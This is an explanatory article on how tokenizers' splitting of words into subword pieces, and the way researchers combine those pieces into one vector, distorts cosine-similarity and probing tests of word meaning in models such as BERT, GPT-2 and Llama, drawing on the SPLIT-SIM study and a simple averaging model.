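# How subword counts and shared subwords distort word similarity tests in language models

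## What is compared when two words are compared inside a language model?

A language model is a program that predicts text by computing on vectors (lists of hundreds or thousands of numbers, also called activations). Researchers often examine these vectors directly to find out whether a model holds a concept. They may measure how close the vectors for two words are, assuming that words with related meanings will have vectors that are close together. Or they may train a simple classifier to recover some property of a word from its vector alone, such as whether the word names an animal. Both methods need one vector per word, but the model has no single vector for many words. Before the model runs, a separate program called the tokenizer cuts the text into pieces from a fixed vocabulary, and the model then looks up a vector for each piece. Some pieces are whole words, but many are fragments.

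BERT, a model used in much of this research, has a piece for *marina* but none for *marinate*. Its tokenizer splits the verb into *marina* + *##te*, where ## marks a piece that continues a word. If a researcher represents *marinate* by the average of its two pieces' vectors, half of that average is the vector for *marina*. The two words will then tend to score as similar before the model has processed anything, though one is about cooking and the other about boats. Garí Soler, Labeau and Clavel (2024) report this split in *The Impact of Word Splitting on the Semantic Content*, along with BERT's split of *stationery* into *station* + *##ery*, which has the same problem.

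A cut can suggest the opposite of what a word means. Hofmann, Pierrehumbert and Schütze (2021), in *Superbizarre Is Not Superb*, point out that BERT's tokenizer joins part of *bizarre* to the prefix *super*, which associates a negative word with *superb*. They trained BERT to tell positive from negative words of this kind, first with the usual cuts and then with cuts at the boundaries between prefix, stem and suffix. Cutting at these boundaries raised the F1 score, a measure of classification quality that runs from 0 to 1, from 0.624 to 0.639. On a second task, sorting words from Reddit by topic, the score rose from 0.664 to 0.701. These gains look small, but the labels are noisy enough that human judges reached only 71 percent on a sample of the sentiment words.

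### How a tokenizer cuts words

The most common method of splitting words into subwords is byte-pair encoding (BPE), which the Llama, Gemma and Qwen2 models use, according to Hugging Face's *Tokenization algorithms*. *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2015) adapted it from a data-compression technique so that translation systems could handle words outside their vocabulary. BPE training starts with single characters. The algorithm counts every pair of neighbouring symbols within the words of a corpus, merges the most frequent pair into a new piece, and repeats this until the vocabulary reaches the size the developer chose.

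Hugging Face's *Byte-Pair Encoding tokenization* works through a corpus of five distinct words. The pair *u* + *g* occurs 20 times (10 in *hug*, 5 in *pug*, 5 in *hugs*), more often than any other, so *ug* becomes the first new piece. The next pairs are *u* + *n* (16 occurrences), *h* + *ug* (15) and *p* + *un* (12).

| Word | Count | Start | After *ug* | After *un* | After *hug* | After *pun* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
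| pun | 12 | p u n | p u n | p un | p un | pun |
| hug | 10 | h u g | h ug | h ug | hug | hug |
| pug | 5 | p u g | p ug | p ug | p ug | p ug |
| hugs | 5 | h u g s | h ug s | h ug s | hug s | hug s |
| bun | 4 | b u n | b u n | b un | b un | b un |

After four merges, the two frequent words are single pieces and the three rarer ones are still in two. A frequent word adds its whole count to every pair inside it, so those pairs are merged early and the word soon becomes a single piece. Rare words are merged later, except where they contain a common string, as *hugs* contains *hug*. Most rare words are still in pieces when training stops, which for GPT-2's tokenizer was after 50,000 merges.

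The merges also determine which words share a piece, and spelling is a poor guide to that. The tokenizer splits a new word into characters and applies the learned merges in order. *Bug*, which is not in the toy corpus, becomes *b* + *ug*, so it shares its first piece with *bun* and its last with *pug*. It shares no piece with *hug*, although the two words differ by only one letter, because *hug* is now a single piece with its own vector.

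Two other methods are widely used. WordPiece, which BERT uses, also merges pairs, but it picks the pair that occurs together most often relative to how often each half occurs overall. UnigramLM, which the model XLNet uses, starts with far more candidate pieces than it needs and repeatedly discards the least probable ones, as Mielke, Alyafeai and colleagues (2021) describe in *Between words and characters*.

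Tokenizers split words differently because their methods and training corpora differ. An and Rudinger (2023), in *Nichelle and Nancy*, give the example of *Nancy*, which is one piece in BERT but two in GPT-2 (*N* + *ancy*). A word's piece count therefore depends on the tokenizer, and a word list balanced for piece count in one model may be unbalanced in another. Small changes in spelling can also have large effects on the split. Matthews, Starr and van Schijndel (2024), in *Semantics or spelling?*, changed one letter of *contenders* to make *contelders*, and BERT's split went from *contender* + *s* to *con* + *tel* + *ders*, with no piece in common.

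### From pieces to the residual stream

The model first looks up a stored vector, called an embedding, for each piece of the input. Each piece in the vocabulary has one embedding, which the model uses whatever word the piece came from. The *station* in *stationery* therefore starts with the same vector as the *station* where trains stop. These vectors make up the embedding layer.

A stack of transformer blocks then modifies them. Each block has two parts. Attention copies information from one position in the text to another, and an MLP (a small feed-forward network) transforms what is already at a position. Both parts add their output to a running vector at that position, for which Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, use the name residual stream. If $e_i$ is the embedding of the piece at position $i$, and $a_i^{(l)}$ and $m_i^{(l)}$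 are what attention and the MLP add in block $l$, then after $L$ blocks the stream holds

$$x_i^{(L)} = e_i + \sum_{l=1}^{L}\left(a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}\right),$$

leaving aside some rescaling steps. The embedding $e_i$ stays in this sum at every depth. As Elhage and colleagues note, information persists in the stream unless a later layer actively deletes it, so the trace of a piece can outlast the layer where it entered. Models do combine a word's pieces into something word-like on the way up, a process called detokenization, which Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, locate in the first 6 to 30 percent of layers.

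### Getting one vector from several pieces

If a word is a single piece, the researcher uses the stream at its one position. If a word is split, the researcher needs a rule, called a readout, to turn the several positions into one vector. For example, BERT splits *hitchhiking* into *hitch* + *##hi* + *##king*, and each of the three usual readouts produces a different vector for it.

The mean readout averages the vectors $h_1, \dots, h_n$ at the word's $n$ pieces:

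$$\bar{w} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} h_i.$$

Garí Soler and colleagues describe it as the most common choice. *Hitch*, *##hi* and *##king* each contribute a third.

The last-piece readout takes only the vector at the final piece, in this case *##king*, which is a separate vocabulary entry from *king* and is unrelated to monarchs. It suits models such as GPT-2 and Llama, where each piece can attend only to itself and earlier pieces, so the final piece is the first position that can hold information from the whole word. At the embedding layer, the final piece's vector does not yet contain any information from the earlier pieces. Busigin and Pinter feed Llama 2-7B artificial splits such as *po* + *or* for *poor* and *err* + *or* for *error*. At the embedding layer, the last-piece readout gives both words the same vector, that of *or*.

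The longest-piece readout keeps only the piece with the most letters, *hitch*, on the theory that longer pieces carry more of the meaning.

### Scoring closeness, and checking the scores

The usual measure of closeness between two vectors $u$ and $v$ is cosine similarity,

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert},$$

which is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposed. Researchers commonly read a high cosine as similar meaning. Matthews and colleagues warn against this. They compared words with their one-letter misspellings in the same 100 words of context, and found that the fewer pieces a word had, the more its vector changed. Some change is reasonable, since *contelders* is not a word. It is harder to see why meaning would make the size of the change depend on piece count.

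Researchers check whether a model's similarity scores track meaning by comparing them with an outside standard, often a set of human ratings. For instance, *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) validates a model's scores against SimLex-999, a set of human similarity ratings for 999 word pairs. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (2025) similarly compares people's judgements of how typical an item is of its category with the cosine between the item's vector and the category's average vector, including at the embedding layer.

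The statistic in all these comparisons is Spearman's rank correlation, $\rho$. It replaces both lists of scores by their ranks and measures how far the ranks agree. With $n$ pairs, no ties, and $d_i$ the difference between the two ranks of pair $i$,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

Identical orderings give 1 and unrelated ones about 0.

The familiar rating sets are of little use for studying split words because they contain so few. Garí Soler and colleagues found that BERT's tokenizer leaves both words whole in 96 percent of the SimLex-999 pairs they examined. They built their own set and scored it with WordNet, a hand-made database that arranges word senses in a hierarchy from general to specific. They used Wu-Palmer similarity, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the closest shared ancestor of two senses is further down the hierarchy. This measure is a rough substitute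 for human judgement, correlating with SimLex-999 ratings at 0.55 for nouns and 0.39 for verbs.

Spearman's $\rho$ depends only on the order of the scores, not on their level. For three pairs from this set, WordNet gives *accordion*–*guitar* 0.80, *tomfoolery*–*loafing* 0.63 and *ethanol*–*fuel* 0.46. A model that gave them cosines of 0.70, 0.60 and 0.50 would have the order right, so $\rho$ would be 1. Adding 0.15 to all three cosines would leave $\rho$ at 1. But BERT splits both *tomfoolery* and *loafing*, and none of the other four words. If splitting adds 0.15 to that pair alone, its cosine rises to 0.75, the highest of the three, and $\rho$ falls to 0.5, although how the model represents the words' meanings has not changed.

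BERT's scores show both kinds of effect. With the mean readout, pairs of split words have clearly higher cosines on average than other pairs, although the WordNet scores are distributed the same way in every group. Yet for most kinds of word, BERT ranks pairs of split words less accurately, so their higher cosines are not a sign that it represents them better. For nouns with a single sense, $\rho$ is 0.49 when neither word is split, 0.41 when one is and 0.43 when both are. When all the pairs are pooled, it falls to 0.38, lower than in any of the groups, as the made-up example suggests it would (part of the drop comes from using a single layer for every pair). For pairs of split words, using only the longest piece instead of the mean lowers $\rho$ from 0.43 to 0.26. The exception is nouns with several senses, which BERT ranks slightly better when both words are split.

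### Probes

The other test trains a classifier, called a probe, on the vectors. A linear probe multiplies the vector $h$ by a matrix of learned weights, adds a constant for each class, and converts the results into probabilities:

$$p(y \mid x) = \mathrm{softmax}(W h + b).$$

*Psychological Concept Neurons* (2026) follows the standard procedure of training one such probe at each layer and comparing the probes' accuracies to see where in the model a property becomes easy to read out. High accuracy means that a linear rule can recover the label from the vectors, but not necessarily that the model uses the property. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) points out that a probe can also score well by memorizing which word is which.

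Probe results, like cosines, depend on the readout. *What are They Thinking?* (2026) reports that a probe for the concept of ambition in the model Llama-3-8B was 87 percent accurate at the embedding layer when it received the average of all the vectors in the text. Probes that received only the final piece's vector were close to 50 percent accurate at that layer, which is the level of guessing. No transformer block had run at that point, so the average was in effect a summary of which pieces the text contained, and that was evidently enough to get most of the answers right. The texts were whole passages, which offer far more clues than a single word, so the 87 percent figure can't be assumed to hold for word-level probes.

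### Piece count, shared pieces and frequency

A confound is a property that varies along with the one under test and could produce the result by itself. An and Rudinger studied one in first names. Models treat names differently by race and gender, but White and male names are also more likely to be single subwords in BERT, so a difference between *Nancy* and *Nichelle* might come from how the names are split. They compared groups of names that differed in only one of these properties and found that each property had its own effect.

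Two words may score as similar in meaning because both are split into several subwords, or because they share a subword. Word frequency is a third confound, and it is hard to separate from subword count because tokenizers keep common words whole and split rare ones.

Claims that a concept is present "already in early layers" are the most vulnerable to these confounds. The vectors there are still close to the embeddings of single pieces, and *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that a linear probe identifies the piece from them with high accuracy. High cosine similarity or an accurate probe in those layers may therefore come from the pieces alone, without any word-level concept.

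## What do piece counts and shared pieces do to a similarity score arithmetically?

Averaging several vectors cancels much of what is particular to each and keeps what they have in common. If all the pieces in a vocabulary have something in common, the averages for two split words will be similar even when the words are unrelated. If the words also share a piece, that piece enters both averages. We can use a simple model to estimate how large these two effects should be. The model is an illustration, not a published result, but it agrees with a published formula for words with no shared piece.

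### The mean readout

Two unrelated pieces often have a cosine above zero. Researchers call this anisotropy, and Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, measure it as the average cosine of randomly chosen tokens. Such a baseline would arise if every piece contained the same component $c$. Suppose that the vector of piece $i$ has length 1 and is the sum of $c$ and a part $u_i$ that belongs to that piece alone:

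$$v_i = c + u_i, \qquad \lVert c \rVert^2 = a, \qquad \lVert u_i \rVert^2 = 1 - a.$$

Suppose also that the particular parts are at right angles to $c$ and to one another, which is nearly true of random directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions. The cosine between two different pieces is then $a$, the baseline similarity.

The mean readout of a word with $m$ distinct pieces is $c + \frac{1}{m}\sum u_i$. The common component survives whole, while the particular parts shrink to an average of squared length $(1-a)/m$. The squared length of the mean is therefore $a + (1-a)/m$. The dot product of two such means, for words of $m$ and $n$ pieces, contains $a$ from the common component. Each shared piece adds $(1-a)/(mn)$, because its particular part has weight $1/m$ in one mean and $1/n$ in the other. With $s$ shared pieces,

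$$\cos = \frac{a + \dfrac{s(1-a)}{mn}}{\sqrt{\left(a + \dfrac{1-a}{m}\right)\left(a + \dfrac{1-a}{n}\right)}}.$$

For BERT's embedding layer, Garí Soler and colleagues report an average cosine of 0.44 between random pieces that do not carry the ## mark. With $a = 0.44$ the formula gives these scores:

| Piece counts | Nothing shared | One shared piece | One shared piece, after centring |
|---|---|---|---|
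| 1 and 1 | 0.44 | (same word) | (same word) |
| 1 and 2 | 0.52 | 0.85 | 0.71 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.56 | 0.79 | 0.58 |
| 2 and 2 | 0.61 | 0.81 | 0.50 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.41 |
| 3 and 3 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.33 |

None of these scores depends on what the words mean. Two unrelated three-piece words score 0.70, compared with 0.44 for two unrelated single-piece words. The formula gives *marina* and *marinate* 0.85 because *marina* is a single piece and also one of the two pieces in *marinate* (*marina* + *##te*).

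A shared piece raises the similarity score most when the words have few pieces. It adds 0.33 for words with 1 and 2 pieces, 0.19 for 2 and 2, and 0.10 for 3 and 3. Having more pieces raises the score even without sharing, and this nearly offsets the smaller gain from a shared piece, so pairs with one shared piece score about 0.8 whatever their piece counts.

It matters that the pieces are distinct, because averaging a vector with itself changes nothing. *Pooling and Semantic Shift* (2026) makes a similar point about long texts. It compares texts lengthened by repeating each sentence with texts lengthened by adding other sentences, and concludes that averaging over varied content, not length itself, makes their vectors crowd together.

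### When the count effect is large

Mitra and Kumar (2026), in *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant*, derive the formula for sequences with nothing shared. They write $\rho$ for the ratio of the particular part's squared length to the common part's, which here is $(1-a)/a$, and obtain

$$\cos \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + \rho/m}\,\sqrt{1 + \rho/n}}.$$

This is the formula above with $s = 0$, after dividing top and bottom by $a$. To check it they averaged random vectors in 4,096 dimensions, with no language model involved, and the cosine depended on sequence length as the formula predicts. (Psychometricians have used the equal-length case, $na/(1+(n-1)a)$, since 1910 to predict how much more reliable a test becomes when they lengthen it.)

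Mitra and Kumar also tested Mistral-7B, a language model, on English sentences and their translations. The ratio of the two token counts explained 23 percent of the variance in cosine similarity for French and 33 percent for German. Some of this may reflect content, since a loose translation can differ from its original in both length and meaning. They argue against that reading because another measure, centred kernel alignment, showed almost no dependence on length. But that measure averaged 0.9997 on these sentences, so there was hardly any variation for length to explain. It also needs matching positions in the two texts, and two different words usually don't have them.

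Mitra and Kumar write that the effect grows with anisotropy, but their $\rho$ falls as anisotropy rises, and the formula puts the largest effect in the middle of the range. If $a$ is 0, unrelated words score 0 at every piece count, and if $a$ is 1, all words score 1. Going from two single-piece words to two two-piece words raises the score by

$$\frac{2a}{1+a} - a = \frac{a(1-a)}{1+a},$$

which peaks at 0.17 when $a$ is about 0.41. BERT's embedding layer, at 0.44, is close to the worst case.

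In many newer models, $a$ is close to zero. Guha (2026), in *Representational Capacity*, computed the cosines between all token embeddings in about 45 open models. In most of the larger ones, the cosines cluster tightly around zero. For Llama 3.1 8B, the mean plus two standard deviations is only 0.055. Even with $a = 0.05$, two unrelated three-piece words would score 0.14, but two two-piece words with one shared piece would score 0.55. In such a model, shared pieces distort similarity scores at the embedding layer more than piece counts do.

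Many small models, including small versions of Llama, Gemma and Qwen, instead belong to a group with wide distributions, where Guha found average cosines typically between 0.1 and 0.9. Nearly all models in this group use the same matrix to look up input pieces and to score output pieces. Switching from a large model to a small one in the same family may therefore bring the count effect back.

The baseline also changes with depth. Timkey and van Schijndel measured a baseline of 0.885 in the last layer of GPT-2. At that value of $a$, two unrelated two-piece words would score 0.94, which covers nearly half the distance between the baseline and 1.

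### What centring removes

Centring subtracts the average vector before computing similarity. In the simple model the particular parts cancel in a large vocabulary, so the average is $c$. Subtracting it has the same effect on the cosine as setting $a$ to 0, and the formula becomes

$$\cos = \frac{s}{\sqrt{mn}}.$$

After centring, unrelated words score 0 whatever their piece counts. Shared pieces still raise the score, and by more than before. Two two-piece words that share one piece now score 0.5, while unrelated pairs score 0. Before centring, the scores were 0.81 and 0.61.

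The count effect disappears only if the subtracted average is correct for the words being tested. Suppose the average is off by a vector of squared length 0.05, perhaps because the researcher computed it from a different set of pieces. Two unrelated single-piece words then score 0.08, while two unrelated three-piece words score 0.21. The split words have shorter vectors because their pieces were averaged, so the same error makes up a larger share of them.

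Measurements on longer texts show that centring can fall short. In *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, Liu and Shu (2026) cut each of 20,000 Reddit comments to its first 10, 20, 40, 80 or 150 words and averaged its token vectors from DeBERTa, a relative of BERT. The mean cosine between comments rose from 0.904 at ten words to 0.968 at 150. The simple formula, fitted to the ten-word score, gives 0.993 at 150 words, which overstates the rise. A likely reason is that the words of one comment share a topic, which averaging does not cancel. The pieces of one word may become similar in the same way after the transformer blocks have run.

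After centring, the mean cosine was 0.337 at ten words, 0.026 at forty and 0.321 at 150. Liu and Shu explain that this U shape arises because very short and very long comments each occupy their own region, away from the overall average.

Liu and Shu also found a case in which centring reversed a real effect. In an earlier experiment, short stories by writers who had received an idea from an AI system were more alike than stories by writers who had not. Liu and Shu reproduced this difference with three encoders, at 0.58 to 1.03 standard deviations, but after centring, the AI-assisted stories came out as less alike than the others. The AI-assisted stories were closer to the overall average, so subtracting it left them with short vectors, which cosine similarity weights the same as long ones. Split words can have the same problem under the mean readout, because averaging brings them closer to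 the common component.

Timkey and van Schijndel found that one to five dimensions dominate the cosine in upper layers. These dimensions have averages far from zero and unusually large variances, and centring corrects only the averages. Timkey and van Schijndel recommend standardization, which subtracts each dimension's average and divides by its standard deviation. BERT's embedding layer does not have this problem. Removing its most influential dimension hardly changes which pairs are similar.

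### The last-piece readout

The last-piece readout does not average pieces, so piece count has no effect of its own at the embedding layer. If the two final pieces are the same vocabulary entry, the cosine is 1 whatever the words mean, as with *po* + *or* and *err* + *or*. Otherwise the score is the baseline, 0.44 in BERT. A shared first piece contributes nothing, so *marina* and *marinate* fall from 0.85 under the mean readout to 0.44.

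The value can be slightly below 1 in models such as GPT-2, which add a position vector to each piece's embedding. If two words follow the same context but one has two pieces and the other has three, their final pieces are at different positions and get different position vectors.

Whether two words share a piece depends on how the tokenizer marks word boundaries. Jacobs (2022), in *Lost in Space Marking*, gives the example of *polynomials*, which shares the piece *polynomial* with its singular if the tokenizer marks the beginnings of words, but not if it marks the ends. *Neoconservative* and *conservative* share a piece only if the tokenizer marks the ends. In BERT, *conservative* and *##conservative* would be separate entries, so a single-piece word can share a piece only with a split word that begins with it. Two words can therefore have a cosine of 1 under the last-piece readout only if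 both are split.

### Why a shared first piece persists with depth

The scores so far are for the embedding layer. Under the mean readout, the effect of a shared first piece cannot disappear in the transformer blocks of GPT-2, Llama and similar models, because their attention is causal. No position can draw on later ones, so the pieces that follow cannot change the shared piece's vector.

When two words share a first piece and follow the same context, the two inputs are identical up to and including that piece, so their embeddings there are identical too. What the first block adds at the shared piece depends only on these positions, so it adds the same vector in both inputs. The same is true of every later block, because each starts from identical vectors. *Autoregressive Modeling with Lookahead Attention* (2023) uses the general result that, under causal attention, the vectors of a shared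 beginning do not depend on what follows, at any layer.

A shared first piece therefore has exactly the same vector in both words at every layer, and the mean readout always includes it. If the piece vectors at some layer are equally long and otherwise unrelated, the formula holds with that layer's baseline as $a$. Two two-piece words with the same first piece then score at least 0.5, however clearly the model distinguishes them at their final pieces. This minimum depends on the vectors' relative lengths, and drops to 0.2 if the final pieces' vectors are twice as long as the first piece's.

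The result doesn't apply to BERT, because its attention runs in both directions and the first piece's representation can include information from the rest of the word. The result also requires the same preceding context. If the contexts differ, the two representations of the first piece can differ too.

Springer, Kotha and colleagues (2024), in *Repetition Improves Language Model Embeddings*, describe the same problem in sentences. "She loves summer but dislikes the heat" and "She loves summer for the warm evenings" have identical vectors for their first three words, so averaging over all the words overstates how similar the sentences are. Using Mistral-7B, they tested whether averaged vectors could identify which of two sentences was closer to a third. Averaging did poorly when all three sentences began alike and one of the two ended differently, but did well when the difference came at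 the beginning.

Their remedy is to feed the text in twice and average only over the second copy, where even the first word can draw on the whole first copy. Without further training, this raised scores on a standard collection of embedding tasks by more than 9 percent. A researcher could do the same with single words, which should weaken the overlap but not remove it, since the shared piece's embedding remains in the residual stream.

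The last-piece readout avoids the problem in another way, by using only the last position. *Small Heads, Strong Decisions* (2026) notes that this is the one position with access to the whole input. With this readout, a shared first piece initially has no effect on the score, and the effect of a shared last piece can fade as that position takes in the rest of the word. But the readout depends heavily on that one position, and its high accuracy collapsed when Springer and colleagues added a single random token to the end of each sentence.

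### Where the formula is too simple

For words with nothing in common, the formula gives mixed pairs, with one single-piece word and one split word, a score of 0.52 or 0.56, which is higher than for two single-piece words and lower than for two split words. In measurements, however, mixed pairs tend to score lowest, as Garí Soler and colleagues found in BERT.

The order can change if word-initial pieces and continuation pieces have separate common components, $p$ and $q$. Let each have squared length $a$, and let $r = p \cdot q$ be the average cosine between an initial piece and a continuation piece. A single-piece word contains only $p$, whereas the mean of a two-piece word contains $(p+q)/2$. With nothing shared, the scores become

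$$\cos_{1,1} = a, \qquad \cos_{1,2} = \frac{(a+r)/2}{\sqrt{(1+r)/2}}, \qquad \cos_{2,2} = \frac{a+r}{1+r}.$$

With $a = 0.44$ and $r = 0.20$, two single-piece words score 0.44, a mixed pair scores 0.41 and two two-piece words score 0.53. The measured scores fall in the same order. Mixed pairs score lowest whenever $r$ is below about 0.26, because the split word contains a component that the single-piece word lacks.

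Two papers offer some evidence for separate components. Downey, Blevins and colleagues (2023), in *Embedding Structure Matters*, plotted the embeddings of XLM-R, a multilingual relative of BERT, and found that the pieces within each script form two groups, roughly those that begin words and those that occur inside them. Liu, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *The Direction of Ignorance*, found a similar division in the larger Llama 3.1 models, where *house* with and without a leading space lie on different arms of the plot. But they call the observation preliminary, and it concerns the matrix that scores output pieces. Guha found that a token's input and output vectors are largely at right angles in models that keep the two matrices separate, so the division may not hold in the embedding layer.

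The explanation fails in BERT's embedding layer. Garí Soler and colleagues report an average cosine of 0.44 between initial and continuation pieces, the same as between two initial pieces, and 0.46 between two continuation pieces. Setting $r$ to 0.44 restores the original order. However, their word scores come from higher layers, where separate components could have developed.

If a model does have separate components, ordinary centring will not remove the count effect. Suppose the subtracted average lies halfway between $p$ and $q$. With the same values of $a$ and $r$, two unrelated single-piece words score 0.18 after centring and two unrelated two-piece words score 0, so the single-piece words now look more alike than the two-piece words. A single-piece word and a three-piece word score −0.11. Before taking the mean readout, subtracting one average from the initial pieces and another from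 the continuation pieces would bring all three scores to 0.

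## Do words split into more pieces score as more similar?

The averaging formula predicts that two unrelated split words will score higher than two unrelated single-piece words. Garí Soler and colleagues compared such pairs in four models published between 2018 and 2020: BERT, ELECTRA, XLNet and CharacterBERT. Pairs of split words scored higher in all four. But CharacterBERT has no pieces to average, so averaging can't be the whole explanation.

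### How the SPLIT-SIM test set works

SPLIT-SIM, the test set that Garí Soler and colleagues built, contains about 100,000 pairs of English words. In a third of the pairs, BERT's tokenizer keeps both words whole; in another third, it splits both; and in the rest, it splits only one. The researchers divided the WordNet similarity scale into five equal intervals and drew the same number of pairs of each of these three types from every interval, so the reference similarities have the same distribution in each type. If a model gives one type higher cosines, closeness in meaning, as WordNet measures it, doesn't explain the difference.

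The set has four parts: nouns with one sense, nouns with several senses, verbs with one sense and verbs with several. Part of speech and number of senses both affect how well BERT's cosines match a reference, so mixing the parts could hide an effect of splitting or create a false one. Nouns with one sense have 22,500 pairs of each type, but verbs with one sense have only 850. WordNet scores pairs of senses, so for words with several senses the reference is the highest similarity between any sense of one word and any sense of the other.

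For each word, the researchers collected ten web sentences containing its dictionary form, so that the tokenizer would split it the same way every time. They computed the word's vector in each sentence and averaged the ten vectors.

ELECTRA has the same tokenizer and vocabulary as BERT but was trained on a different task. XLNet has its own tokenizer, so the researchers sorted the pairs again for it, which left the three types unequal in size. CharacterBERT is a variant of BERT that builds one vector per word from the word's letters. The researchers sorted its pairs by how BERT would split the words. CharacterBERT is a useful control because it doesn't split words into pieces, so any difference it shows between the types must come from the words themselves.

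### Split pairs have higher scores

In BERT, split pairs clearly score highest on average. Mixed pairs tend to score lowest, though the gap between them and single-piece pairs is smaller, and the score ranges of all three types overlap. These cosines come from the layer at which BERT ranks each part of the set best, which is layer 6 of 12 for nouns with one sense and layer 10 or 11 for the rest. The other three models show the same pattern, though it is weaker for nouns in XLNet.

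Garí Soler and colleagues partly explain this by suggesting that continuation pieces may lie closer together than other pieces because they occur in similar surroundings. But the average cosine between continuation pieces in BERT's embedding layer is only slightly higher (0.46 against 0.44), which adds about 0.01 to the averaging formula's score for two unrelated three-piece words. The difference could matter more if it grows in higher layers.

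Neither explanation applies to CharacterBERT. Its higher scores must reflect something that the words BERT splits have in common, possibly rarity. The researchers do not report the size of CharacterBERT's gap, so it is unclear how much of BERT's gap has the same source.

Whatever the cause, Garí Soler and colleagues warn against comparing scores across pair types, even for words with the same part of speech and degree of ambiguity. A cosine that is high for two single-piece words may be only average for two split words. A researcher who counts every pair above a fixed cosine as related will therefore accept too many pairs of split words. As a simple correction, they suggest shifting the scores of split pairs down into the range of single-piece pairs, though the best amount may depend on the application.

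### Higher scores do not mean better rankings

Spearman's $\rho$ depends only on order, so its value within each pair type measures how well a model ranks those pairs, regardless of how high their scores are. The table gives $\rho$ between cosine and WordNet similarity with the mean readout. Each cell lists $\rho$ for single-piece, mixed and split pairs, in that order, each at its own best layer.

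| Words | BERT | ELECTRA | XLNet | CharacterBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nouns, one sense | 0.49, 0.41, 0.43 | 0.48, 0.42, 0.45 | 0.51, 0.46, 0.46 | 0.48, 0.41, 0.47 |
| Verbs, one sense | 0.43, 0.33, 0.41 | 0.42, 0.36, 0.36 | 0.50, 0.34, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.28, 0.35 |
| Nouns, several senses | 0.38, 0.38, 0.41 | 0.32, 0.38, 0.45 | 0.38, 0.39, 0.45 | 0.31, 0.31, 0.43 |
| Verbs, several senses | 0.37, 0.34, 0.33 | 0.34, 0.30, 0.31 | 0.37, 0.35, 0.34 | 0.31, 0.25, 0.31 |

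Except for nouns with several senses, the three models that split words into pieces all rank single-piece pairs most accurately. Their $\rho$ is 0.02 to 0.11 lower for split pairs. For CharacterBERT, which doesn't split words, $\rho$ drops by at most 0.04 on the same pairs, and none of the drops is statistically significant. This suggests that splitting itself causes some of the drop in the other models.

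Mixed pairs usually have the lowest $\rho$. Garí Soler and colleagues attribute this to the fact that only one word's vector is an average, and that the two words tend to differ more in frequency. CharacterBERT's results favour the frequency explanation. CharacterBERT doesn't average pieces, but its $\rho$ for mixed pairs still falls by 0.06 to 0.11 in the same three rows, about as much as BERT's.

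Nouns with several senses are an exception, since all four models rank split pairs better than single-piece pairs. Garí Soler and colleagues considered whether this was because the single-piece nouns were unusually ambiguous. But the single-piece verbs with several senses have even more senses and occur as pieces in more split words, and verbs don't show the same pattern.

The exception may depend on the reference. The researchers repeated the comparison with FastText, an older set of word vectors, instead of WordNet. For nouns with several senses, BERT's $\rho$ was then 0.52 for single-piece pairs, 0.40 for mixed pairs and 0.49 for split pairs. ELECTRA and XLNet also ranked single-piece pairs best, while CharacterBERT ranked single-piece and split pairs about equally well. For nouns with one sense, BERT's disadvantage on split pairs grew, with $\rho$ falling from 0.65 to 0.46. But FastText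 builds a word's vector partly from sequences of letters, so it may rate words as similar because of their spelling.

### Split words catch up in later layers

In BERT's early layers, $\rho$ is lower for pairs with at least one split word than for single-piece pairs. It then rises faster for pairs with a split word and stays more stable for single-piece pairs. Garí Soler and colleagues conclude that split words gain more from context. A fragment such as *##king* can belong to many words, so the model needs the surrounding text to represent its meaning well.

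ELECTRA and XLNet show the same tendency. CharacterBERT's results vary much less with depth, as one would expect of a model that starts with a vector for each whole word. In BERT, nouns with several senses are again an exception, because all three types follow similar curves from the first layers.

The types usually peak at different layers, so using one layer for all words can favour one type over another. This risk is greatest in early layers, where split words may do poorly only because the model has not yet combined their pieces.

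### More pieces, and pieces that break a root

Accuracy fell as the number of pieces rose in only about half of the comparisons, even though short fragments carry little meaning. Among BERT's split pairs with one sense, those with six or more pieces in total had a higher $\rho$ than those with four or five: 0.49 against 0.37 for nouns, and 0.51 against 0.35 for verbs. For words with several senses, the pairs with more pieces had the same $\rho$ for nouns and a slightly lower one for verbs. ELECTRA and XLNet gave mixed results.

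One reason may be that the first piece is less useful in BERT than its length suggests. Garí Soler and colleagues tested this on words without prefixes, suffixes or other internal structure. They left out either the first or the last piece before averaging the rest. Leaving out the first piece usually gave the better ranking. For mixed pairs of single-sense nouns with three pieces in total, $\rho$ was 0.51 without the first piece and 0.42 without the last. Yet the first piece is the longest in 56 to 60 percent of the split words in SPLIT-SIM, which may help explain why the longest-piece readout does badly in BERT. The mean readout gives the first piece less weight as the number of pieces grows.

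Where the tokenizer splits a word also matters. Garí Soler and colleagues used MorphoLex, a database of the roots and affixes of 70,000 English words, to find splits that break a root, such as BERT's split of *saltshaker* into *salts* + *##hak* + *##er*. In all six comparisons, XLNet ranked pairs better when the roots were intact. ELECTRA did so in five and BERT in four. For split pairs of single-sense nouns, XLNet's $\rho$ was 0.58 with intact roots and 0.43 with broken ones.

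The results for CharacterBERT help separate the effect of the cuts from the difficulty of the words. It ranked noun pairs with broken roots slightly better than those with intact roots, so the nouns with broken roots are not harder in themselves. But for split pairs of verbs with several senses, its $\rho$ was 0.54 with intact roots and 0.30 with broken ones. This gap is larger than BERT's (0.48 against 0.32), so the difference for these verbs probably does not come from the cuts. Garí Soler and colleagues also count *marina* + *##te* as intact, so words with intact roots can still share a misleading piece.

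Changing how words are split after training doesn't help. The researchers tried FLOTA, a tokenizer that prioritizes the longest available pieces and follows the structure of words more closely than BERT's own. It lowered BERT's $\rho$ for split pairs of single-sense nouns from 0.43 to 0.34, and results also got worse on the other sets with split words. FLOTA sometimes drops part of a word, but results were also worse for words where it dropped nothing, probably because BERT had learned from text that was split differently.

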